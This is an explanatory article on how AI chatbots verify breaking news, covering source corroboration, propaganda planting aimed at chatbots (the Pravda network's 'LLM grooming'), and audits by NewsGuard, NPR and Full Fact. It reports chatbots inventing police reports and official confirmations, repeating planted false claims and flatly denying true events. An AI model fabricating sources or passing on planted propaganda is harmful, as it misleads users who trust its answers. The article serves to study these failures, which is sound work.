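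One likely reason is that a single official statement can confirm an event, whereas refuting a rumour requires showing that it didn't happen. A rumour that is still unresolved after half a day is therefore somewhat less likely to be true than it was at the start, although nearly a third of these rumours were never confirmed or refuted.

Twitter users tended to support unresolved rumours and to deny them only after someone had debunked them. News organisations generally posted confident messages with evidence, but some of these messages spread claims that turned out to be false. A chatbot that searches five hours after a false rumour starts will probably find many posts supporting it, a few from reputable outlets, and no refutation. The study is ten years old and covers one platform, so the exact times may have changed.

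### Which steps a chatbot can carry out

A chatbot with search and image tools can do several of these steps, sometimes faster than a reporter. Other steps depend on being there in person or on people being willing to talk.

| Step | What software can do | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Trace the origin | Find and date earlier public copies | Access to private messages and closed groups |
| Ask how the source knows | Check whether a report explains this | An answer from the source |
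| Find a second source | Compare reports and look for a shared origin | New witnesses, if every report has the same origin |
| Check place and time | Compare an image with maps, weather and other footage | Someone on the spot when no comparison exists |
| Approach those concerned | Write and send the questions | Their trust, and time for a reply |
| Attribute | Name the source of each claim | Nothing further |
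| Correct | Search again and revise the answer | A way to reach people who got the old answer |

Reuters considers its own journalist or camera generally the best source on an event they witnessed. A chatbot can't witness events, so it could only know about the raid on Caracas through someone who was there. An AI agent can email a press office, but a frightened official needs more than a message before talking. At the Associated Press, a manager must know an anonymous source's name and keep it confidential. The source is trusting people who can lose their jobs for revealing it.

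A chatbot also has less time to verify a report, because its user expects an answer in seconds, while a news agency can hold a story until a second source calls back. The chatbot can still tell the user what it hasn't confirmed and suggest asking again later.

Corrections are a bigger gap, although developers could close much of it. Gary Marcus found that ChatGPT's denial of the raid had disappeared within a couple of hours. People who had already read the denial would learn it was wrong only by asking again or seeing the news elsewhere. A developer could keep a list of conversations about unsettled events and notify the users involved when the answer changes, much as the Associated Press asks other outlets to carry its corrections.

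A chatbot can also imitate verification without doing any. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) found many cases of this in *CANDY*, which tested 19 AI models on Chinese news claims. One example involved an invented story about a butcher in Jilin Province who killed 12 people over a land dispute. A model replied that the story was not a rumour, citing a police report and confirmation from the local government, neither of which existed. Because the reply cited an official document and a second authority, as a well-sourced news story would, a reader who knew the rules of journalism might have found it more convincing.

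In a sample of 100 breaking news claims, about 30% of the models' replies used stock phrases, such as saying that official institutions had emphasised the incident and that CCTV and the BBC had covered it. The models answered from their training alone. A search tool makes it easier to catch an invented confirmation, such as a police statement, because the reader can ask for the source page and look for the statement there.

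GPT-4o fabricated much less often when a claim was phrased as a question. Guo and colleagues took 200 claims for which the model had made up support and rewrote them in two ways. When the claim stated that the event had not happened, 93% of the replies still contained fabrications, and 57% of the explanations switched to supporting the new version. When the claim became a question, only 14% of the replies contained fabrications. So "Did a butcher kill 12 people in Jilin?" is a safer prompt than the same claim written as a statement. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may be less sensitive to wording.

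### Do people judge claims better with an AI assistant?

If software can do some of the steps and people can do others, they might do better together than either would alone. Guo and colleagues tested this with 48 people and 140 claims, half from before GPT-4o's training cutoff in late 2023 and half from after. The participants had four levels of education, ranging from elementary school to a master's degree. They worked unaided, with the Chinese search engine Baidu, with GPT-4o, or with a version of GPT-4o that could search the web. The table shows the published accuracy figures averaged over the four education levels.

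| Who judged the claims | Claims from before the cutoff | Claims from after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 67% | 68% |
| GPT-4o alone | 78% | 71% |
| People with Baidu | 78% | 78% |
| People with GPT-4o | 83% | 78% |
| People with GPT-4o and web search | 85% | 82% |

People did better with any kind of help than with none. For older claims, they did 4 to 5 points better with GPT-4o than with an ordinary search engine, but for claims from after the cutoff, the difference was less than one point. The model's advantage seems to have come largely from what it had learned in training, which doesn't help with new events. When GPT-4o could also search, it kept a lead of about 4 points over Baidu.

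People and the model also made up for each other's errors. On the newer claims, master's students alone scored 73% and GPT-4o alone 71%, but master's students using GPT-4o scored 83%.

Guo and colleagues conclude that people with GPT-4o consistently outperformed people with web search, but in their figures master's students did slightly better with Baidu on the older claims, and undergraduates did slightly better with it on the newer ones. The differences are too small to mean much in either direction. Each combination of education level and type of help had only three participants, so one careless person could move a score by several points.

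A second study, from the MIT Media Lab, examined how well people judge news once they no longer have a chatbot's help. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people in the US and the UK for four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether four headlines with pictures were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o and Google search, and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items without help.

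Accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points after the discussions. This probably overstates the benefit in everyday use, because the researchers had first tried the system on 55 items and removed the six it got wrong. The chatbot therefore never argued for a false verdict in the study.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. People who started with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations, and people who started with the right answer almost always kept it. Those rates and the 21-point gain imply that people were right about 73% of the time before the discussion. If the chatbot had been equally persuasive when it was wrong, it would have persuaded about 59% of people (81% of 73%) to give up a correct answer on each of the six items. Adding those items back would reduce the average gain to about 13 points. The gain would be larger than that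 if people are harder to talk into a mistake than out of one, which may be the case.

The more widely reported result is that accuracy without help on the new items at the end of each session was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. This was almost entirely because participants increasingly accepted fake items as real. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes this as a decline from before the study started, but both scores come from the end of a session, when people had just used the chatbot. Accuracy at the start of a session, before any help, fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, which could be due to chance.

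That pattern fits a short-lived effect better than a lasting loss of skill. Rani and colleagues mention dependence on the chatbot and tiredness as possible causes. All the participants used the chatbot, so there is no comparison group to show how much accuracy would have fallen without it. Still, the results give good reason to doubt that people learn to spot fakes by watching a chatbot do it. According to MIT News, about a quarter of participants felt they were improving while their scores went down.

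Danry suggests that people learn more from chatbots that ask questions than from chatbots that give the answer. The evidence is correlational. In conversations about fake items, guiding questions correlated with higher accuracy before the chatbot's help (0.46), while giving the answer at the start correlated with lower accuracy (−0.31). But the chatbot had each person's first answer and instructions to argue with people who were wrong, so it may have asked more questions of people who were already doing well.

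Both studies used claims that someone had already settled, so neither shows how much a chatbot helps while the facts are still unclear. At that stage, the chatbot's questions could instead help it trace the claim. A user who pastes in a startling report often knows where it came from, such as a news agency's website or a friend's message, and the chatbot usually doesn't, so it could start by asking "Where did you see this?"

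## When agreement between sources counts as evidence

Within seconds, a chatbot can find ten web pages that report the same thing. Whether they are better evidence than one page depends on where each page's information came from. If nine are rewrites of the tenth, the chatbot has found only one report. The same problem arises when propagandists post a story on many websites at once, and when several chatbots give the same answer.

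### Corroboration and repetition

A second source **corroborates** a claim when it supports the claim and did not get it from the first source. A source that got the claim from the first is only repeating it. On 3 January 2026, every outlet that carried Trump's announcement of Maduro's capture was repeating Trump. Delcy Rodríguez's demand for proof of life corroborated the capture, because her government had its own information.

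People often assume that a story is probably true if many outlets report it. This is reasonable when the outlets have checked the story separately, since a mistake is less likely to get past ten editors than past one. Newsrooms' two-source rules are based on the same idea.

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman explained why the number of sources can mislead. He asked how a lay person should choose between experts who disagree, and whether to side with the majority. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, and a rumour that someone hears from four people who all accepted it uncritically. In both cases, the extra believers add no evidence that the belief is true.

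Goldman's proof uses the likelihood ratio from Bayes' rule. For two sources, X and Y, the combined ratio is

P(X reports it | true) / P(X reports it | false) × P(Y reports it | X did, true) / P(Y reports it | X did, false)

If Y reprints everything X publishes, Y will repeat X's claim whether it is true or false, so Y's report adds no evidence. The same is true if Y reprints only 40% of X's stories, as long as Y is just as likely to pick up a false story as a true one. Goldman calls such a source a "non-discriminating reflector". Y's report adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when the claim is true than when it is false. This could be because Y saw the event separately, or because Y examined X's reasons and was ready to reject them.

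### How much three reports are worth

Suppose a claim has a 20% chance of being true before anyone reports it, or odds of 1 to 4. Each source would report it with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false, so one report has a likelihood ratio of 4. Three outlets then publish the story.

| How the outlets got the story | Combined ratio | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| All three independently | 64 | 94% |
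| One reported it and two copied | 4 | 50% |
| An even chance of either | 6.3 | 61% |

For the last row, the chance of seeing all three reports is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8³ = 0.656 if the claim is true, and 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 0.104 if it is false. Dividing the first by the second gives 6.3.

The 61% is lower than the midpoint between 94% and 50% because the agreement is a sign of copying. Three independent sources would all carry the story 11% of the time, compared with 32% for one source and two copiers. Once all three have reported it, the chance that two of them copied rises from 50% to 75%.

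Now suppose a chatbot cites ten pages that make the same claim. If all ten are independent, the odds that the claim is true are more than 260,000 to 1. If nine of them rewrite the tenth, a news agency's story, the probability is still 50%. If these two cases are equally likely at the outset, the probability is 53%, which is lower than three reports would give. This is because ten independent sources that each miss a fifth of true stories would rarely all carry the same one, so copying becomes by far the more likely explanation.

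The calculation assumes ten known outlets, any of which could have chosen not to report the claim. A search engine leaves out pages that don't mention the claim, so a chatbot can't tell how many newsrooms looked at the story and dropped it. Some of the ten pages may not contain the claim. In a Washington University in St. Louis study reported by NPR, about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, were not supported by the cited sources.

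A chatbot could look for signs that reports share an origin, such as an agency credit, identical quotations or the same spelling mistake. If it found that ten pages carrying a story all relied on one agency, it could tell the user so, which would be more useful than giving ten links that look like ten separate confirmations.

### Whether a copied report can still count

Some philosophers think Goldman dismissed copied opinions too quickly. In *When experts disagree*, Coady argues that the principle behind Goldman's argument isn't true in general, that the proof depends on an illegitimate assumption, and that the guru and rumour examples are unconvincing. The objection is most plausible when people choose what to pass on. A rumour about a factory closing has to be repeated by people who work there, and some of them wouldn't repeat it if it didn't fit what they knew.

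Jennifer Lackey went further in 2013, in an argument that Barnett's *Belief Dependence* sets out and disputes. Barnett's example is a student who cheats in a logic exam by looking at three equally good classmates' answers. Anna has one answer, while Beth and Chad have another, but Chad copied his from Beth. It seems that Chad's answer shouldn't count. Lackey replies that it depends on how Chad copied. If he checked Beth's working, or at least considered whether she was reliable, his agreement is some evidence that she was right. If he copied blindly, his answer counts for nothing because he was irrational, so Lackey sees no need for a separate rule about dependence.

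To extend the worked example, suppose each of the two copying outlets would run an agency's story 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false, because an editor sometimes catches a mistake. Each copy has a ratio of 1.5, and together they raise the probability from 50% to 69%. Goldman's formula allows for this kind of filtering, so much of the disagreement is about how carefully real people and newsrooms choose what to repeat. The 69% assumes that the two editors judge the story independently, and the second copy adds little evidence if both editors trust the agency's name.

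Barnett agrees that checking can add weight but doesn't think irrationality explains every case in which more people agreeing adds none. He imagines a chicken whose sex nobody can see directly. One person judges by its head movements and decides it is female. Millions of others judge by its walk and decide it is male. Both methods are 90% reliable, everyone applies them correctly, and nobody copies anyone. The millions are rational, yet together they count for no more than the one person, because once one of them has judged by the walk, the rest are certain to agree. On Barnett's account, an opinion adds nothing if it could have been predicted with certainty from the opinions already counted.

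During the Israel-Iran war in June 2025, a false story spread that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown to Iran. Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*, a NewsGuard audit, traced it to social media posts with screenshots from the flight-tracking site Flightradar24, which showed a plane icon above Iran. The *Telegraph* in Britain and News.com.au in Australia, both of which NewsGuard rates as reliable, ran the story. Six days after it first appeared, NewsGuard put it to 11 chatbots, and six repeated it as fact. Perplexity's automated account on X posted that "multiple credible reports" confirmed it.

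The reports from several usually credible outlets all relied on the same misreading of the flight data. It makes little difference whether the outlets copied one another or each misread the same map. The auditors checked the flight numbers and emailed Flightradar24, which confirmed that no plane belonging to Cargolux, the airline in the screenshots, had entered Iranian airspace. Cargolux said the same, based on its own tracking. A chatbot would have learned nothing more about where the planes went by reading another twenty articles based on the screenshots.

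### Data voids and planted stories

Copying is most misleading when there are few other sources. A data void is a subject on which searches return little reliable text, so unreliable text ranks near the top. Some voids last for years because few journalists cover the subject. Breaking news creates temporary ones because a checked report takes hours longer to write than a false post. Talbot and Olson blame this delay for many of the chatbots' errors in June 2025.

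People can also fill a void on purpose. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites, some with web addresses that name regions of Ukraine. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network publishes no original reporting and collects material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed intended to influence chatbots rather than human readers. Researchers call this tactic LLM grooming. The planted text can reach a chatbot through its training data or a search.

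Lawfare, a website about law and national security, distinguishes this from laundering, in which a Russian operation such as Storm-1516 passes a story through so many sites that it eventually turns up in ordinary searches. Laundering makes a story look corroborated. DeepSeek's false answer about the petition to impeach Taiwan's president cited Russia's Sputnik, while Microsoft's Copilot cited AmigoNews.net, which NewsGuard lists among 13 fake news sites reportedly under Chinese government control. A user who compared the two answers would have seen two apparently unrelated sources agree.

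Estimates vary on how often chatbots repeat false claims from the Pravda network. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that they had done so in 33% of their answers. Two months later, its *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) put the failure rate for such claims at 24%, including cases where the chatbot gave no answer.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much lower figure. On 22 April 2025, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok from Manchester and Bern, using four separate instances of each chatbot in each city. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported the false claim. Thirty-four answers linked to a Pravda site, but only four of them used the link to support the claim. About a third of the other 30 presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports", which still gives it more credit than it deserves.

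The links appeared in answers to narrow questions. Fourteen answers with links were responses to questions taken from NewsGuard, and 20 to questions the researchers had based on details found only in Pravda stories, such as whether the Pentagon supervised 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. Broad questions about widely covered topics, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine, didn't produce links. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda because they found little else. If grooming were working, they argue, the links would have appeared across all kinds of questions.

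That conclusion is stronger than the evidence allows. A planted story would also be most likely to surface where it has no competition, so the same pattern would appear if the planting had worked. The researchers acknowledge that someone could target a void deliberately, but they think Pravda doesn't, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject. Ridl, a site about Russian politics, argues that the two sets of findings are compatible, since propaganda spreads most easily where reliable information is missing. Copilot also produced nearly all the Pravda links, although the same gaps existed for the other chatbots, so how a developer selects and filters pages must matter too.

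The study by Alyukov and colleagues gives better evidence than NewsGuard's tests of how often an ordinary user would meet such a claim. The user would have to ask something very specific about a poorly covered subject, and the chatbot's safeguards would have to fail. NewsGuard's figures are higher because its tests made this more likely. Alyukov and colleagues say the March report used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, counted some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation, and didn't publish its full list of prompts. But their study covers only one day, one language and 13 questions.

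States can also influence chatbots through ordinary media. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders in Chinese than in English. The researchers linked this to state control of the Chinese press and found a similar pattern for other countries with little media freedom. Chinese outlets publish plenty of text about China's leaders but are not free to disagree, so their agreement is weak evidence.

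### What NewsGuard's audits measure

NewsGuard has audited the leading chatbots since 2024, at first monthly and later quarterly. It chooses ten false claims that are spreading online and puts each one to every chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone who wants to spread it (Euronews, 2025). Analysts then classify each answer as a debunk, a repetition of the false claim or a non-response. The fail rate includes both repetitions and non-responses.

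| Month | Repeated the claim | Non-response | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

The fail rate for June 2025 was 40%. The auditors blamed the many breaking news events that month, including the Israel-Iran war and the shooting of two state lawmakers in Minnesota. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reported a fail rate of 25% for July. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported that chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026.

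Chatbots are unlikely to have become much better in July and much worse in August. Each audit tests a different set of only ten false claims, so a single claim that fools every chatbot in all three wordings adds ten percentage points to the share of answers that repeat false claims. This weakens the headline result of NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), which compares August 2025 with August 2024. If the comparison had used July 2025, that share would have risen by only two points, from 18% to 20%. The fall in non-responses is better established because it is much larger.

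Scores for individual chatbots are even less certain. NewsGuard (2025) first published scores for named chatbots with its August 2025 results. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reports that Claude gave the fewest false answers (10%) and Inflection's chatbot the most (57%). Perplexity debunked every false claim it was tested on in August 2024 but repeated false claims 47% of the time a year later. If each chatbot answered 30 prompts, as NewsGuard's method implies, Claude gave three false answers and Perplexity gave 14. Differences this large are probably real, but a gap of two or three answers could be luck.

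A third of the prompts imitate someone trying to produce propaganda. They usefully test whether a chatbot can be misused, but they make the failure rate higher than it would be for readers who only want to know what happened. Counting every non-response as a failure is also harsh, because "I can't confirm this" may be the best available answer when a story is hours old.

The most serious limitation of the audits is that they include only false claims, so a chatbot that denied all startling news would get a perfect score. On this test, ChatGPT's reply to *Wired* about Maduro, "That didn't happen," would have looked like a debunk. An audit has to include both true and false reports to find out whether a chatbot can tell them apart.

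### NPR's comparison with search engines

The August 2026 test by NPR and NewsGuard has the same limitation, but it compared chatbots with the search engines people would otherwise use. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote one neutral and one leading question about each story, without asking for propaganda, and collected the answers in mid-July.

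NPR checked whether each answer opened by correcting the claim, accurately analysed the claim or its sources at any point, and reached the right conclusion. It classed answers that met all three criteria as debunks, those that met none as complete failures, and the rest as "muddled". Chatbots debunked the story about three quarters of the time.

To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR counted a result as a failure only if nothing in it challenged the false story. A page of search results failed if all its relevant links repeated the story uncritically, so one link that questioned it was enough to pass, whether or not a user would have clicked on it. Even by this standard, which was generous to search engines, chatbots failed less often. AI summaries failed more often than both. Google's debunked most of the stories, but Bing's debunked fewer than half.

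NPR's headline said the chatbots did "surprisingly well", while NewsGuard's a year earlier said false information had nearly doubled. The debunk rates behind them are only about ten points apart, 75% and 65%, and NewsGuard's test included the propaganda requests. The headlines differ mainly because they compare the chatbots with different things, and NPR's comparison is more useful to someone deciding where to look something up.

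Some answers in the test identified a likely origin for repeated reports. On the Taiwan petition, ChatGPT wrote that the numbers "appear to originate from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts". A user can infer from this that many pages with the same number may have only one source. Meta AI did worse on a claim that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment there. It attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had published no such report. The story came from a video that imitated the magazine's branding. Meta AI didn't mention until its sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

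The companies objected to the method. Google argued that such queries are rare and that many of the answers NPR marked as failures contained useful context and links. The test is also weak evidence of how AI tools handle the first hours of a story, because many of the false claims had been online for months, giving fact-checkers time to respond. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools make more mistakes when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. His research also suggests that adding fact-checking articles to training data greatly improves models' answers.

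### Before and after the fact check

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested what chatbots answer before its fact-checks are published. From February 2026, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking. They put the question to Grok 4, ChatGPT 5 and three versions of Gemini just before publishing their article, and asked it again afterward.

In the first five months, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. A single entry could cover mistakes by several models, so counting each model's mistakes separately gives a higher total.

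| Model | Entries with an error before publication | Entries with an error after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 23 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 1 |
| ChatGPT 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 2 |

Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so these counts can't be converted into error rates. Of the 33 entries from before publication, 27 were about pictures or videos. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted as real a fake photograph of the Ryanair plane window that a passenger had nearly been sucked out of. ChatGPT described a video game clip as real footage of Israel's missile defences. Gemini 3.1 Pro called real footage of a 2020 market fire AI-generated.

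In 13 of the 33 entries, at least two models gave the same wrong answer. Four of the five models accepted an AI-generated image of Earth as a photograph from the Artemis II moon mission. Anyone who asked a second chatbot to check the first one's answer could easily have had a wrong answer confirmed. Chatbots that search the same web and learn from similar training data can make the same mistakes, like the people in Barnett's example who all judge the chicken by its walk.

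After the fact checks appeared, every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture corrected itself, as did those that had mistaken a Green Party campaign video in Bengali for an election celebration. Grok dropped its false claim about Number 10 North, in which it had treated an unrelated council lease as proof of early preparations. It also corrected its answer about an AI-generated picture of Jewish charity ambulances on fire. In several cases, the models cited Full Fact's articles in their new answers.

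Other errors remained. Two Gemini models still treated the Artemis II image as real, although Grok and another Gemini model now used Full Fact's article to debunk it. Grok still accepted as genuine a fake image of people forming a chain around a power plant in Iran, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was still wrong about the market fire. When Full Fact first asked about Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, Grok attributed an invented quotation to him. After the fact check, Grok removed the quotation but said Mamdani wasn't the mayor.

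OpenAI and Google both said the trial didn't reflect how people use their products, because Full Fact had reached the models through an API, a connection for software developers. Google added that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when it tried them. But Google ran its test after Full Fact had contacted it about the results, when the fact checks were already online, so the test can't show what users would have seen on the website before then. The models' age doesn't explain all the errors either, since Gemini 3.1 Pro belongs to the latest generation Full Fact tested and appears in nine of the 39 entries.

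OpenAI's other objection is stronger. Some prompts contained links to social media posts rather than the image or video itself, so a model may have had to answer without seeing it. When Full Fact asked about an AI-generated image of a rally in Wigan, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified it as "the back of a bus" and ChatGPT as a car boot sale. Both models probably answered without seeing the picture. But users also paste in links, and a chatbot that can't open one should say so instead of guessing what it shows.

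The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show how many corrections were due to the fact checks. Other coverage had appeared by the second round, and a chatbot can give different answers to the same question by chance. Alyukov and colleagues found that repeated answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash differed in 17% of cases on whether they supported a false claim, compared with 3% to 4% for the other chatbots. The best evidence that Full Fact changed an answer is that the new answer cited its article.

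Those citations also show how much the chatbots depended on human checkers, since they were passing on the results of Full Fact's work. This is useful to people who would never have found the article, but it isn't a second opinion. If Full Fact had made a mistake, an answer based on its article would probably have repeated it, and a user who compared the two would have found that they agreed.

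## Choosing between true, false and not yet known

Most of the wrong answers that Full Fact recorded came before it published its fact checks. At that stage, a search may find nothing that settles a claim, and a chatbot that must choose between "true" and "false" can only guess. Fact-checkers and the developers of automated checking systems therefore use more than two verdicts.

### Four verdicts

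*OpenFC* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses four verdicts for its automated fact-checker, because most test collections have labels that fit one of them. The example in the table is the claim "The mayor resigned on Monday."

| Verdict | What the evidence does | Example of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Establishes the claim | A resignation letter dated Monday |
| Refuted | Contradicts the claim | A resignation letter dated Thursday |
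| Conflicting evidence | Credibly supports and contradicts the claim, with no way to settle it | The deputy mayor confirms the resignation and the press office denies it |
| Not enough evidence | Falls short of all the other verdicts | Articles about the mayor that don't mention a resignation |

People easily confuse "not enough evidence" with "refuted". One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the claim and the evidence could both be true. If the claim is that a mayor resigned on Monday, a resignation letter dated Thursday rules it out, but an article about the mayor's budget doesn't. Wang and colleagues state that a verdict of "not enough evidence" does not imply that the claim is false.

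The verdict also depends on where the checker looked. SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, labels a claim "no information" when its 5,183 research abstracts neither support nor refute it. Wang and colleagues left claims with this label out of their tests because their system searches the whole web, where the evidence might exist.

A reader learns more from conflicting evidence than from insufficient evidence. If the deputy mayor and the press office disagree about a resignation, the reader knows that at least one of them is wrong and whom to ask. If nobody has mentioned a resignation, the reader knows only that the search found nothing.

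### One claim over a week

Suppose someone posts on social media, "A ferry has sunk off Naples with 200 people on board." The post contains two claims, which may need different verdicts.

| Time | What a search finds | "A ferry has sunk" | "200 people were on board" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | Several posts with the same photograph | Not enough evidence | Not enough evidence |
| First day | The coastguard confirms the sinking and counts 231 people. The ferry company's list has 200 | Supported | Conflicting evidence |
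| First week | Investigators find that the list left out 31 small children | Supported | Refuted |

In the first hour, a chatbot could accurately report that people are sharing a photograph of a sinking ferry and that neither the coastguard nor the company has confirmed it. After a day, the disaster is confirmed but the number is disputed, so a single verdict on the whole post would mislead. Readers could take "supported" to mean that the number is settled, or "conflicting evidence" to mean that the disaster is in doubt. The investigators' finding settles the number because it explains why the two counts differed. Without such an explanation, the checker would have to keep reporting both counts.

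### When silence counts against a claim

Now suppose that no reliable source ever mentions a sinking. Whether this is evidence against the post depends on how likely it is that a real sinking would still be unreported. Call that probability *s*. If the post had an even chance of being true before the search, and a false story would never get reliable coverage, the probability that it is true after an empty search is

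*s* / (1 + *s*)

The next table compares the ferry example with a claim that a worker was injured on a building site in a small town. The values of *s* are illustrative.

| Time since the post | Ferry: *s* | Ferry: probability it is true | Injury: *s* | Injury: probability it is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 60% | 38% | 95% | 49% |
| One day | 2% | 2% | 80% | 44% |
| One week | 0.1% | 0.1% | 70% | 41% |

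If a search finds no coverage after a day, it is very likely that no ferry sank, but the same lack of coverage is only weak evidence about whether a worker was injured. Missing coverage is evidence against an event when, if it had happened, someone would have covered it by now and the search would have found the coverage. That depends on how important the event is, how much time has passed, whether reporters can reach the place and whether the search used the local language. A model's lack of memory of an event after its cutoff is not evidence against the event, because the model would have no memory of it even if it had happened.

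Even after a week, no source contradicts the ferry claim. A chatbot that calls it false should therefore explain its inference, for example by saying that no news agency or coastguard has reported a sinking and that a disaster of this size would have been reported within hours. The user can't judge that reasoning if the chatbot only says that the claim has been refuted.

### Claims that nobody has contradicted yet

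*Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) showed that automated checkers often cannot refute new false claims by finding text that contradicts them, although early designers often assumed they could. One of its examples is a false claim that producing COVID-19 vaccines might mean killing 500,000 sharks. Before fact-checkers looked into it, no source said that vaccine production would not kill sharks, because nobody had a reason to write that. The fact-checkers refuted the claim by showing that it relied on the false premise that the vaccines used squalene, a substance harvested from sharks.

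Glockner and colleagues read the fact checks of 100 false claims from the American sites PolitiFact and Snopes. They set aside 25 that text-only software couldn't handle, such as those about manipulated images, and sorted the other 75 by how the fact-checkers had refuted them.

| Main method | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Showed that the claim's basis didn't support it, such as a misread law | 35 | 47% |
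| Found evidence that directly contradicted the claim | 20 | 27% |
| Traced the claim to a source that wasn't credible, such as satire | 14 | 19% |
| Established that no trusted evidence supported it | 5 | 7% |
| Relied on expert statements | 1 | 1% |

Software that only looks for contradictions could therefore refute at most about a quarter of these claims. The table also shows that professionals occasionally treat a lack of evidence as a reason to reject a claim.

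Temporal leakage had hidden this weakness in test results. It occurs when a test meant to use only information known before a chosen date includes later information. In MultiFC, a large collection of claims with search results attached, 69.7% of 16,244 false claims came with text from a fact check or text that repeated its verdict. The researchers detected these cases automatically, and their hand checks suggest that the real share was about 77%. A model they trained on PolitiFact claims from this collection chose the right verdict 59% of the time with leaked evidence and 26% of the time without it. No fact check exists for a claim in its first hour, so the lower figure better indicates how such a model would have handled breaking news.

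### Two opposite responses to missing coverage

Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, used a strict rule to distinguish missing evidence from contradictory evidence. They had GPT-5 mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory, without a search tool. A second model, GPT-4.1 nano, extracted up to ten claims from each article in a sample and compared them with Wikipedia or pages from selected websites.

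The instructions for the second model include the rule "Absence of evidence is NOT evidence of absence." If the evidence doesn't mention something, the verdict must be "insufficient", never "refuted". In the instructions' examples, an article gives a school's opening year as 1920. If the evidence gives 1850, the claim is "refuted". If the evidence shows only that the school is in Paris, the verdict is "insufficient".

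In a random sample of 1,000 articles, 567 were about subjects that Wikipedia covered. On average, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims in those articles, refuted 1.2% and had too little information to settle 30.5%. A checker that counted the unsettled claims as false would have reported about 32% of claims as false instead of 1.2%.

The rule didn't remove all the confusion. The researchers' software also searched the model's explanations for phrases such as "does not mention", and used them to change 2.3% of the "refuted" verdicts to "insufficient". A human who reviewed 99 of the verdicts based on Wikipedia agreed with 94% of the "insufficient" verdicts and 82% of the "refuted" ones.

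Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content*, describe a checker that made the mistake this rule is meant to prevent. Their system used GPT-4o in two separate roles, to examine the video and to search the web. A smaller model, trained on labelled videos, then combined the results into a verdict of real or fake. They tested the system on Chinese videos from Douyin and Kuaishou and English videos from TikTok.

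One real Chinese video reported that a man had fallen at a construction site and a steel rod had gone through his armpit and out of the back of his head. The searching model found no matching news report and labelled the video fake. The model examining the video also labelled it fake because the accident seemed so improbable, so nothing corrected the error. Luo and colleagues point out that the accident might have happened somewhere with little English-language reporting, or that local outlets might have used different words for it. The searching model stopped when it could have tried other search terms.

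The same reasoning gave the right answer for a TikTok video claiming that an asteroid had hit the moon. The model found no credible report of an impact and called the video fake. Astronomers and news agencies would have covered an impact, whereas an accident on one building site could easily go unreported. LLMpedia's rule would have labelled both claims "insufficient", which is right for the accident but too cautious for the asteroid. The strict rule suits an encyclopedia, where most missing facts are minor, but a news checker also needs to estimate how much coverage to expect.

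The published results suggest that the searching model rejected real videos too often. Based on the study's breakdown of verdicts, it labeled 95 of 238 real Chinese videos (40%) and 101 of 200 real English ones (51%) as fake. The study doesn't report how many of these errors came from missing coverage. The final model reduced the error rates to 23% and 11%, partly by using the other GPT-4o model's assessment.

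### Rarely choosing "not enough evidence"

Wang and colleagues designed OpenFC to avoid the leakage that Glockner and colleagues had found. The system is a small Qwen model that can make up to 30 searches and page visits for each claim. Its tools block known fact-checking sites and remove any page that has no clear date or was published after the claim's release date, so the model has to work with what was available when the claim appeared.

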